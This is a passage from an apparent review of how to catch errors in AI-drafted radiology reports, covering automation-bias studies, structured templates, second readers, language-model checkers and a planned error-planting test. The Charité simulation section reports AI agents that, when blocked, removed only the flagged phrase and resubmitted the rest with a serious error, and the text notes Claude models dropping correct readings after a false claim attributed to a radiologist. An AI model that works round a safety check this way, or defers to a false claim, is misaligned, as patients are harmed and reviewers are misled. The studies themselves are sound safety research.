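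The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI gave the first opinion as when a radiologist did, after adjusting for whether that opinion was right. This was mainly because the second readers cancelled the AI's false alarms. But the AI had raised so many false alarms that final decisions were less accurate with the AI first (80.8%) than with a radiologist first (85.0%).

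Several features of the study could explain why automation bias didn't prevail. The second readers had received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, whereas Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions, which may have increased their trust. Many of the false alarms were also easy to reject. The radiologists cancelled 63% of those on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Their scepticism worked best on obvious mistakes, and a plausible wrong word is more like a false alarm on a benign mass. The researchers' affiliations include Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

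Second readers also corrected errors more often when they were told who had read first (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they weren't told). This supports labeling AI-written sentences on the screen, though the evidence on labels is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described by Roy and colleagues, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

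Scepticism also causes errors. On 13 occasions, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, while no second reader dismissed a cancer that a colleague had marked. A department that trains its radiologists to distrust drafts should expect them to delete some correct findings.

### The effort of going back to the image

Checking "right" against a chest X-ray takes a second. Checking "irregular margin" on a chest CT means finding the slice, choosing the display setting for lung tissue and zooming in, and checking "growing" means repeating those steps on last year's scan. The descriptors that take the most work to check are often the ones where a reader can find an error only by looking at the image.

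Dictation requires some of this effort. A radiologist who dictates "irregular margin" has normally just looked at the margin in order to describe it. An AI draft supplies the phrase before anyone has looked, so the radiologist can sign the report without examining the margin, and it will look the same as if they had.

A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased the errors. These results may be compatible, because a complex task isn't quite the same as a laborious check. A department can look for the pattern in its own corrections. If most of them involve measurements and comparisons with old scans, the effort of checking is a likely cause of the missed errors,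 and making those checks quicker should help more than another warning about AI.

### Reading the image before the draft

If the radiologist examines the scan before the draft appears, the draft can't shape their first impression. This order mainly guards against the draft persuading the radiologist, but it also ensures that somebody has looked at the image, which helps with findings the draft omits.

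Asking readers to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's output may not add much time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists identified findings on X-rays with an AI tool, and this step did not lengthen the task. But they were choosing which findings were present, which is much quicker than describing them. A radiologist who had to write a full report first would lose the time that the AI's draft was supposed to save.

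A workable compromise is to note only the descriptors at the top of the department's ranked table. For the sample report in the first section, the note might be "R upper, 9 mm, irregular, bigger". If writing it takes ten seconds, that uses about a third of the time that drafts saved at Northwestern.

The method fails when the first look is too general. A radiologist who decides "suspicious nodule" and opens the draft has formed no opinion about the margin, so they have nothing to check the draft's "smooth" against. It also fails if the radiologist never compares the note with the final text. People will skip writing the note on a busy day unless the software hides the draft until they have entered something. A hospital whose system opens the draft as the report template, as Northwestern's does, would need to change that.

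### Confirming descriptors one at a time

Another option is to take the most dangerous descriptors out of the prose and make the radiologist check each one separately before sign-off. The Moses experiments offer some support, since people caught more errors when the critical word came first and they had to judge a single statement. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded in 2017 that the methods tried by then, including those focused on verification, had achieved little.

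If the screen shows "Side: left. Confirm?", the radiologist will soon click without reading, since the answer is nearly always yes. An empty box for the side forces them to produce the answer. The software can then compare it with the draft and show a warning only if the two differ. Catching an error should then depend less on vigilance, because the radiologist answers a routine question instead of having to notice a rare mistake. They could still copy the answer from the draft, which is a reason to ask before showing the text.

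Five questions at three seconds each would take 15 seconds, about half of Northwestern's saving. Twenty questions would take more time than the draft saves, and readers would rush them. Most departments could start by asking whether there is an urgent finding, which side a finding is on, and the size of anything close to a treatment threshold.

The software might instead choose what needs attention in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit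 could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. In radiology, a green light could also do harm if the models that set it have only the text, without the images.

### Structured fields

A structured report replaces sentences with a fixed list of items, each with its own menu. An entry such as "Pleural effusion, right: moderate" makes the side and severity easy to find, with less surrounding prose to make a wrong value seem plausible.

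In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of six residents and two medical students as they reported 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The readers first typed free text, then filled in a template, and finally corrected a template that an AI had filled in. Six expert radiologists set the correct answers by majority vote.

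| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reporting time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Agreement with the experts (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gaze on the X-ray, less experienced readers | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Gaze on the X-ray, more experienced readers | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The template saved a lot of time without reducing accuracy. Part of the saving came from typing less, so a department that dictates its reports should expect a smaller saving. The AI's suggestions then improved accuracy, especially among less experienced readers.

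These readers also spent far less time looking at the X-ray once the AI had filled in the template. They may have been searching more efficiently or checking less. Practice could also explain some of the change, because everyone read the same X-rays and used the formats in the same order. The difference in gaze between the empty and the AI-filled template was not statistically significant. Among the more experienced readers, time on the image hardly changed.

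The accuracy gain doesn't measure how many wrong AI entries the readers caught, because a radiologist can reject good suggestions and accept bad ones in the same session. The AI alone agreed with the experts at 0.81, better than any group of readers using its suggestions, so the readers must have changed some correct entries to wrong ones. The researchers had introduced the AI as a work in progress that might make mistakes, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it.

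Templates also have gaps. With both templates, the readers tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs, where a nodule could easily be, and to structures outside the heart and lungs, because no item covered them. The study's template had no entry for a pneumothorax or a bone injury either, although the version the hospital uses for patients includes both.

Every item started at "none" or "normal", so a reader who forgot one would have recorded a healthy result. Starting the items blank would force the reader to decide on each one, though it would take a few more clicks. A reader could still pick the wrong menu option, and that value would be correctly spelled and plausible. The software may then repeat it in the impression.

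### Linking each statement to the image

If effort is the problem, the software could make checking easier. A click on "9 mm, irregular margin" might open the slice on which the model measured the nodule, with the nodule outlined. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the draft shows whether each statement came from a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model or the radiologist, and flags unsupported claims. The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how many errors such links would expose.

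The closest experimental evidence concerns boxes drawn on X-rays. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to decide whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT, in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, the radiologists saw results from a pretend AI, which was wrong in 12 cases. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the hospital would save the AI's result, and whether a box marked the suspicious area. The table covers only the 12 wrong results and the five radiologists whose answers the researchers analysed.

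| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 cases) | Unneeded CTs recommended when the AI said "abnormal" (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not saved, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

In the session with boxes, the share of cancers that readers missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. But the AI drew a box only when it called an X-ray abnormal, so no box pointed at these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other cases and left readers with more attention for the apparently normal ones. Five readers judged four cases, so the improvement amounts to only two or three of 20 decisions. The session with boxes also always came last, when the readers had seen every X-ray three times.

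These radiologists accepted many of the AI's false alarms, unlike the readers in the two 2026 mammography studies. One reason may be that the experimenter read each result aloud, which is harder to ignore than a mark on a screen. The cases were also difficult, since the radiologists recommended an unneeded CT about half the time without AI.

Believing that the AI's result would be kept on file made readers slightly more likely to agree with its false alarms (86.0% compared with 80.5%). The difference for missed cancers (33.0% compared with 26.7%) was not statistically significant. A radiologist may feel safer agreeing with an AI if a lawyer could later find a record of the disagreement. RSNA's article on the Dratsch study lists a sense of accountability among the possible remedies for automation bias, but accountability may make radiologists more likely to agree with the AI if the record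 shows only that they overruled it. Recording the radiologist's reason for a change seems better than deleting the drafts, which would destroy the evidence of where a wrong word came from and would be an overreaction to a difference of about two decisions in 40.

Links fail most clearly when the draft omits a finding or reports it as absent. An omitted nodule has no sentence to click on, and a link from "no pleural effusion" can at best lead to the place where fluid would collect. A link can also make a wrong word seem correct. If the draft wrongly says "smooth margin", the link might still open the correct nodule, and the radiologist may see that the nodule exists and move on without checking its margin. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that AI explanations sometimes increase trust in the AI's wrong recommendations.

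Opening every link would take a long time. In the July 2026 study, median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no AI prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although the cases with more prompts may have been harder. Links are probably best for slow checks, such as measurements and comparisons with earlier scans, where they replace work the radiologist should be doing anyway.

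### Adding a second reader

Adding a second radiologist is the most expensive safeguard, and its benefit is easy to overestimate. Two readers who each catch half of the errors would together catch 75% if their misses were independent. They usually catch fewer, because an error that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for the other, and the first reader may influence the second.

The breast-screening data show that two readers can be far from independent. The second reader confirmed a cancer in 303 of 316 readings (96%) when the first had marked it, but found it in only 20 of 52 (38%) when the first had missed it. Some of the cancers the first reader missed were harder to see. Some second readers may also have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was normal. The study can't separate these two explanations because every second reader saw the first reader's marks.

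Laboratory research on searching for rare targets has also produced mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one experiment in which adding a second searcher reduced misses and another in which it didn't.

How much time a second review takes depends on what the second reader does. Rereading the full scan roughly doubles the work. Proofreading only the text takes about one to three minutes, but it misses errors that can only be found by checking the image. A senior radiologist who revises a junior's edited draft has the image, but the text has already passed through the AI and a colleague, which gives the senior two reasons to trust it.

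In a quicker and more independent review, the second radiologist would see the scan but not the report, and would answer a few questions about the side, the size and whether there is an urgent finding. Software would then compare the answers with the signed report. The radiologist might need a minute for a chest CT if the questions name the region to examine. But naming the region gives away part of the first reader's opinion, and a question about "the nodule" will not reveal a second nodule that everyone has missed.

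Few departments could do even this for every report. It is justified when a wrong word would lead to an irreversible treatment and only the image could reveal the error, as with a head CT before a clot-dissolving drug or a first scan before a kidney is removed. The second look at the head CT has to happen before the drug is given, so a hospital without two radiologists on duty at night would have to ask the stroke doctor to look at the scan instead.

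## Checking report text with software

A department can have a second radiologist review only a few reports, but it can run a checker, software that examines report text for errors, on all of them. The simplest kind applies fixed rules, another uses a language model to read the report, and a third compares the text with the scan. Each kind can find different altered descriptors, but all of them sometimes flag correct wording, which wastes radiologists' time and frustrates them.

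### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a test that a programmer writes in advance, such as "flag the report if the findings and the impression put the same lesion on different sides". To apply this rule to the sample report in the first section, the program splits the text at its headings and looks for "left" and "right" in each part. It links each of these words to the nearest finding, here the nodule, and compares the findings with the impression. If the nodule is in the right upper lobe in one and the left upper lobe in the other, the program shows a warning.

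Linking each side to the right finding is the hard part. "Cyst in the left kidney and solid mass in the right kidney" can be correct even though it mentions both sides, so a program that only looked for the words "left" and "right" would flag many correct reports.

Other rules are easier to write. A unit rule stores a plausible size range for each finding and flags sizes outside it, such as a "9 cm nodule". A score rule adds up the points for a thyroid nodule and compares the total with the one in the report. Another rule can compare the findings with the impression by searching for "no effusion" in one section and "effusion" without "no" in the other. It would miss "the effusion has resolved", which means there is no effusion but contains no negative word.

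How well such rules work therefore depends on how radiologists write. Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, used about 600 text patterns to sort the sentences of 638 CT reports under anatomical headings. The patterns took half a second per report and sorted 83% of the sentences, but the share ranged from 73% for one radiologist to 93% for another. The patterns didn't check for errors, but an error rule that has to recognise a phrase before testing it would probably vary in a similar way.

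A rule gives the same result every time, and a department can see why the rule flagged a report. But the rule finds only the mistakes its programmer expected.

### Language models that read the report

A language model can compare the meaning of two sentences without a rule for each phrase. The department sends it the report with written instructions, called a prompt. The model returns a list of suspected errors, usually with the phrase and the reason for each, and a radiologist decides whether to change the report.

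The prompt can set the order in which the model checks a report. In *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model first checks body parts and sides, then measurements and units. Next, it compares the sections of the report with each other and checks the impression against the findings, including hedges such as "possible". Finally, it looks for missing structures, missing follow-up advice and non-standard terms.

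Medical knowledge also helps a language model find errors that no rule covers, such as "no follow-up needed" below a description of a large lung mass. The same flexibility can lead it to flag a harmless synonym. If a report names the wrong side of the body throughout, the model will miss the error, as will any check of the text alone.

### Models that compare the text with the scan

A vision-language model can check the text against the image. The model can write its own description of the scan and compare it with the report. Another approach is to turn each important descriptor into a question for the model, such as "Which lung contains the nodule?", and have a second program compare the answer with the signed text.

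Only a checker that reads the scan itself could catch a first report that wrongly calls a nodule's margin "smooth" but is otherwise consistent. However, it may misread the scan, which can lead to a missed error or a false alarm. The model should give its reading before it receives the report, because the Claude models described earlier usually dropped a correct reading after a false claim attributed to a radiologist.

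The table shows what each kind could find in principle, if it has no earlier report to consult.

| Altered descriptor | Fixed rules | Language model with the report | Model with the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" in the impression, "right" in the findings | Yes, if the rule links each side to the correct finding | Yes | Yes |
| "Left" throughout instead of "right" | No | No | Yes |
| "9 cm nodule" instead of "9 mm nodule" | Yes, with a size range | Yes | Yes |
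| "4 mm" throughout instead of "9 mm" | No | No | Yes, if it measures accurately |
| "Wider-than-tall" beside an unchanged score | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it judges the shape correctly |
| "Smooth margin" instead of "irregular", with no score | No | No | Perhaps, though experts may disagree |
| "Probably benign" above a referral to the cancer clinic | Only if a rule covers the pair | Yes | Perhaps, but certainty is partly a judgement |

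The checkers in all the studies below had only text, so their catch rates don't apply to the table rows where only the check in the last column might catch the error.

### A test on 1,024 altered reports

Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues published the least encouraging results in June 2026, in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. The researchers took 256 CT, MRI and X-ray reports from one hospital, made four copies of each and put a different kind of error in each copy. They asked two language models whether each report contained an error and, if so, which kind. GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, detected 66.5% of the altered reports. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that hospitals can run on their own computers, detected 54.0%.

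The percentages below combine the published results for the three types of scan.

| Error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place in the body | A lesion in the right frontal lobe moves to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | A stable lung cancer becomes "progressive" | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent CT after normal findings | 78% | 66% |

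The type of scan also made a difference. GPT-4.1 detected 82% of the wrong locations in CT reports but only 49% in MRI reports.

The poor result for impossible findings is surprising but perhaps the least worrying, because a radiologist who read "metal calcifications" would probably notice the error. A lesion on the wrong side is more dangerous and still sounds natural. If the report mentions the side only once, the altered copy may contain no contradiction for the model to detect. Two radiologists confirmed that the errors were plausible, but no radiologist searched the reports without knowing the answers, so we can't tell how many errors a careful human reader could have found.

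The test could not measure a false alarm rate, because every report contained an error. Guessing at random whether each report had an error would have detected about 50% of them, slightly fewer than Llama did. Choosing the correct error category is better evidence that a model found the actual error. GPT-4.1 detected the error and chose the correct category in 48.2% of reports, and Llama did so in 36.0%. This measure may be too strict, since a model can find the erroneous phrase but assign it to the wrong category.

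### Why other studies found higher catch rates

Two months later, *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results. The study tested eight models on errors that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, had made in routine work. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, caught 89% of the errors in the main set of 1,263 reports and 83% in a separate set, with a false alarm rate of 3% on 100 correct reports. It also caught 94% of the errors planted in a set of English reports, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

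Part of the gap comes from the choice of model. All eight models in Wenzhou received the same kind of prompt, and their catch rates in the main set ranged from 65% for GPT-4 to 89% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, caught only 67%. DeepSeek-R1 generates many reasoning steps before it answers, which probably helps but makes it slow. It took about 49 seconds per report, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took eight seconds and caught 85%. A department could run the slower model overnight, but a radiologist waiting to sign would probably prefer the faster one.

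The prompt also affects how well models catch errors. In the June test, the models received a basic prompt with no examples. The Wenzhou prompt defined five kinds of error, included examples and told the model to check the report sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,200 reports with two different prompts. Their more effective, six-step prompt raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 83% and the share of flags that were correct from 80% to 88%. The models improved most on omissions, insertions and errors of interpretation, such as advice to watch a large lung mass that needed immediate attention.

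The choice of errors may explain even more. Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which detected 54.0% of the altered reports in June. In their study, it caught about 85% of the errors when prompted only to reason step by step, and 88% with the six-step prompt. Their scoring was stricter, because the model had to identify the right category and either the right sentence or one next to it. Since the same model did so much better with a fairly simple prompt, the reports and errors in their study were probably easier.

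The way the researchers collected the errors supports this. Li and colleagues used a database of mistakes that hospital staff had already found. Zhou and colleagues excluded any report whose error could be confirmed only by looking at the scan again. These choices make sense for testing a text checker, but they remove many of the alterations that a text checker can't find. An 83% catch rate in such a study is the share of errors caught among those visible in the text.

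Another reason the Wenzhou figures may be a little high is that the researchers used models including DeepSeek-R1 to suggest possible errors while preparing the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but including a model's own suggestions in the key could inflate that model's score. The researchers also refined the prompt on 100 reports from the main set, so the 83% from the separate set is more reliable.

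Even in that separate set, performance depended heavily on the type of error. DeepSeek-R1 caught 28 of 29 location errors but only 10 of 19 errors in which the radiologist had added something wrong. It caught 80% of errors that could change a clinician's understanding of the report and 91% of minor ones, so the overall figure slightly overstates how well it catches the errors that matter most.

An earlier comparison shows that a model can do well without examples in its prompt. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) planted 397 errors in 100 reports and gave four models a prompt that listed the main types of error. GPT-4o caught 88% of the errors, GPT-4 83%, Llama 3-70b 79% and Mixtral 8x22b 73%. On average, the models caught 88% of wrong numbers and 70% of errors of interpretation.

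Those four models raised only one false alarm in 80 checks of correct reports. This count left out comments the models presented as suggestions, such as changing a kidney stone's size from millimetres to centimetres. A radiologist would still have to read these comments before signing, so a department should count them as interruptions.

### A newer model on 95,582 reports

The highest published figures come from a much larger study of newer models, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It used 95,582 Chinese reports from one hospital, of which 4.6% contained at least one error visible in the text. The researchers first compared five models on 10,000 reports. Alibaba's Qwen3 outperformed the others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they used it for the full set.

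Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. The model took just under six seconds per report, and the researchers estimated the cost at well under one US cent.

The study is strong evidence that a recent model can work on ordinary reports, where most of the text is correct. But the first comparison is a weak basis for choosing Qwen3 over the other models. Qwen3's accuracy in that comparison was 96%, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 95% if the sample had the same share of faulty reports as the full set.

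Two senior radiologists created the answer key by labelling every report separately and then settling their differences. Before that discussion, their agreement on which reports were faulty was only 79%, on a measure that ignores the reports both considered correct. Qwen3 matched their final labels more closely than they had matched each other. This could happen if most of their differences were oversights corrected in discussion, but a department should repeat the test on its own reports before expecting a 99% catch rate.

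Qwen3 was better at finding explicit mistakes than at judging contradictions. When it labelled something as an inconsistency between the findings and the impression, it was right 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't grade errors by their effect on patients. Their overall catch rate also includes misspellings and wrongly numbered lines, so it can't be used for altered descriptors alone.

### A model trained to proofread

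Researchers can train an existing model on examples of the errors it should find (fine-tuning) instead of writing a better prompt. Sun, Teichman and colleagues did this with Llama-3-70B in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025). They used GPT-4 to write 828 pairs of invented chest X-ray reports, one correct and one faulty, and to add errors to copies of 307 reports from a public database. They trained the model on about four-fifths of this material and tested it on the rest.

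| Type of error | Caught before training | Flags that were right before training | Caught after training | Flags that were right after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58.8% | 79.7% | 68.8% | 87.3% |
| Left or right | 88.5% | 51.4% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
| Change over time | 60.6% | 50.0% | 63.6% | 91.3% |
| Transcription | 17.1% | 72.7% | 75.7% | 91.4% |

Training helped most with transcription errors, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion". It also made the model's flags more reliable for every type of error, but the model caught fewer left-right errors than before. Because a checker's overall score can improve even when it catches fewer errors of one type, buyers of a trained checker need both its catch rate and the reliability of its flags for each type.

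The result for negation is particularly disappointing because negation ranks first in the table of descriptors. The trained model missed nearly a third of negation errors, such as emphysema described in the findings followed by "no evidence of emphysema" in the impression. GPT-4, without extra training, caught 75.0% of them.

Poor training examples may be part of the reason. Two doctors checked a sample of the invented reports and found that GPT-4 had correctly inserted a left-right error in 63 of 66 but a negation error in only 30 of 48. Most of the bad examples left a finding out of the impression without contradicting it. A model trained on them could learn to identify negation errors incorrectly, and the same flaw in the test reports makes its true catch rate uncertain. Better examples may fix this, since a much smaller version of Llama, trained on the same reports, scored slightly higher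 on negation.

Adding examples to the prompt didn't improve the trained model's overall score either. Yifan Peng, one of the researchers, said in RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* that he had expected examples always to help, but found that their quality and relevance mattered more than their number.

### How many real flags were useful

Sun and colleagues then ran the trained Llama model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. The system flagged a report only if both models found the same type of error, which left 606 flags. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of them, 50 for each type of error. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 cases, and at least one did so in 163.

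The share of useful flags was therefore between 50% and 82%, depending on whose judgement we accept. The radiologists disagreed on 64 flags, nearly a third of those they reviewed, probably because it is hard to tell whether a short impression contradicts the findings or merely summarises them.

Requiring two models to agree reduces false alarms but discards every error that only one model found. Sun and colleagues didn't have radiologists search the unflagged reports, so the study can't show how many errors the system missed.

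Hartsock and colleagues give a second estimate. Besides sorting sentences, their system used a language model to look for contradictions, text that didn't fit the patient's sex, and urgent findings with no record that anyone had told the treating team. It flagged 90 of the 638 reports, or 14.1%. Two radiologists reviewed 41 flagged reports and four unflagged ones, and found false flags in seven. Only flagged reports can contain false flags, so the seven make up about 17% of the flagged reports they reviewed.

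One false flag occurred because the model mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and flagged the patient's sex as wrong. A fixed rule based on the sex in the patient's record would have avoided this mistake. It seems sensible to use rules for facts the hospital already stores and a language model to compare meaning.

A correct flag may still not be worth an interruption. The system graded 44 of the 90 flagged reports as having only minor problems. The share of reports it flagged ranged from 4.8% for one radiologist to 27.5% for another. The second radiologist may make more errors or may write in a style that the model handles less well, and would soon notice being interrupted more often.

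### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alerts when altered descriptors are rare. Suppose a department runs one on 10,000 reports, of which 100 contain an altered descriptor. If the checker catches 85% of those, it raises 85 true alerts. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct reports, it raises 495 false alerts. Only 85 of the 580 alerts, or about 15%, are right.

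The other rows show what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Altered reports in 10,000 | Catch rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 5% | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 99 | 495 | 17% |
| 100 | 85% | 1% | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| 460 | 85% | 5% | 391 | 477 | 45% |
| 6 | 85% | 5% | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Raising the catch rate to 99% hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% triples it. The fourth row uses the share of faulty reports in Wang and colleagues' study, and the last row uses the rate of wrong-side errors in the Wuhan count. A checker that looks only for wrong-side errors therefore needs a very low false alarm rate, which is a good reason to use a narrow rule.

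Li and colleagues made a similar calculation for their own method. They estimated that only 14.5% of its flags would be correct if 2% of reports contained an error, compared with an average of 88% in their test. The test figure was higher because three-quarters of the test reports contained errors, which left far fewer correct reports to flag by mistake.

A checker whose alerts are mostly false can still save time. If a radiologist needs 30 seconds to deal with each alert, 580 alerts take just under five hours. Proofreading all 10,000 reports at the pace of the senior radiologists in the Gertz study would take about 142 hours.

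That saving depends on radiologists still taking the alerts seriously. After dozens of false alerts, people start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. If radiologists dismiss three in ten true alerts, the share of altered descriptors they correct because of the checker falls from 85% to about 60%, even though the software performs as well as it did in testing.

A department can reduce alerts by limiting them to the dangerous descriptors in its ranked table and listing spelling mistakes separately. Wang and colleagues suggest immediate alerts for clear factual errors, such as a wrong side, and gentler prompts for matters of interpretation. Each alert should show the two conflicting phrases together so that the radiologist can judge it in a few seconds. If radiologists reject nearly all the alerts from one rule, the department should fix it or turn it off.

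The absence of an alert can also mislead people. The mammography readers described earlier missed more cancers when the AI had failed to flag them, and a message such as "no errors found" could similarly lead a radiologist to miss errors in a final check of a draft. A more accurate message would be "No contradictions found; not compared with the scan."

### Blocking an AI agent's mistakes

A checker can also stop an AI agent from saving a wrong entry. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Six agents had to write three kinds of record: a summary of a finding and who knew about it, the radiology part of a draft for a cancer treatment meeting, and the status of a recommended follow-up.

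Three radiologists and an AI model prepared 48 cases. For 43 of them, they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. None of these statements contained instructions to the agent. Each agent attempted the 48 original cases and the 43 altered versions at three levels of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 attempts across all agents.

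At the first level, the system checked only basics such as the agent's permissions and the patient's identity. The second level added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was up to date. The third added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which compared each entry with all the documents available to the agent. It looked for unsupported certainty, reversed negation, wrong timing, contradictions and omissions. If a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise it twice.

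A separate program then compared the saved statements with the radiologists' answer key. An error counted as serious if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient, for example by giving the wrong side for a finding that needed treatment.

| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Blocks | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% | None | Not applicable |
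| With rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| With rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

Together, the rules and the language-model checker prevented about a third of the serious errors, lowering the error rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone could have been due to chance. Adding the checker lowered the rate by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). These are averages across all six agents, and the results for individual agents were too uncertain to show a benefit.

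The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With only the basic checks, serious errors occurred in 7.3% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's attempts and 27.1% of GLM-5.3's. Another Claude model had helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

Between 64% and 68% of the blocks stopped correct entries. One badly chosen rule rejected any claim about a task's status if the researchers had not written a specific test for it. This rule caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks at the second level. Without it, 71 of 133 blocks (53%) would have been justified.

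The language-model checker was also rather strict. In earlier tests, it approved only 16 or 17 of 20 correct sequences of actions. When most entries are correct, as with the 10,000 reports, even a modest false alarm rate produces many unnecessary blocks. An agent could also face the same objection several times. In one case, the safeguards blocked MiniMax M3's correct summary four times, and the model never saved it.

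Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents. The number of blocks fell from 240 to 135, but only 28% of the 135 were justified, and serious errors didn't decrease.

Unnecessary blocks did little measurable harm in the simulation because the agents could try again immediately. In a hospital, someone might have to review each block. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent removed the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

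The agents usually had the information they needed. They opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they went on to make a serious error. More than half of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in these cases cited that document. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the misleading cases still ended in a serious error. A checker that is given another document to compare with the report therefore also has to work out which of the two is right.

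### When the checker and the draft share a mistake

A checker is most useful when it catches errors that the drafting model and the radiologist miss. If the same model writes and checks the draft, whatever led it to write "smooth margin" may also lead it to accept the phrase. Using another company's model may help, but that model could have the same weaknesses. In the June test, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B both did worst on impossible findings and next worst on wrong locations.

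The Charité simulation showed little sign of this problem in the one case that could have revealed it, where Gemma-4-31B was both an agent and the checker. Replacing the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't clearly reduce the agent's errors. But this was one small comparison on text, and it doesn't show whether two models would misread the same scan.

Shared information may be a bigger problem than a shared model. If the drafting model has copied the wrong side of the body from the request, a checker that compares the draft with the same request won't detect the error. The checker needs either a source that the drafting model didn't use, such as an older report, or its own reading of the scan.

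A text checker has no access to the scan, which limits how much it can add to human review. Suppose that 60 of 100 altered descriptors contradict other text in the report and the other 40 conflict only with the image. A checker that catches 85% of the first group will find 51 of the 100. A better language model given the same text could find some of the 9 it missed, but not the 40 that require the scan. The radiologist has to find those, so a department that buys a text checker shouldn't use it as a reason to shorten the time radiologists spend comparing drafts with scans.

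## Testing the whole review process with planted alterations

A radiologist and a checker can each do well in separate tests and still let the same wrong word through. A hospital can measure what gets past both by changing some descriptors on purpose, sending the drafts through its normal review, and looking for those changes in the signed reports. The best time to do this is before release, when no patient's treatment depends on the drafts.

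### The test in seven steps

1. Choose three or four descriptors from the top of the ranked table, such as negation, side, and size near a treatment threshold.
2. Collect AI drafts for past scans and change one descriptor in some of them.
3. Ask experts who didn't make the changes to confirm that the original word was right and that the new one could affect treatment.
4. Mix the altered drafts with a larger number of unaltered ones.
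5. Load them all, with the scans and earlier reports, into a separate copy of the reporting system, and switch on every safeguard the hospital plans to use.
6. Have the radiologists who will use the software edit and sign the reports at their usual pace.
7. Compare each planted word with the signed text.

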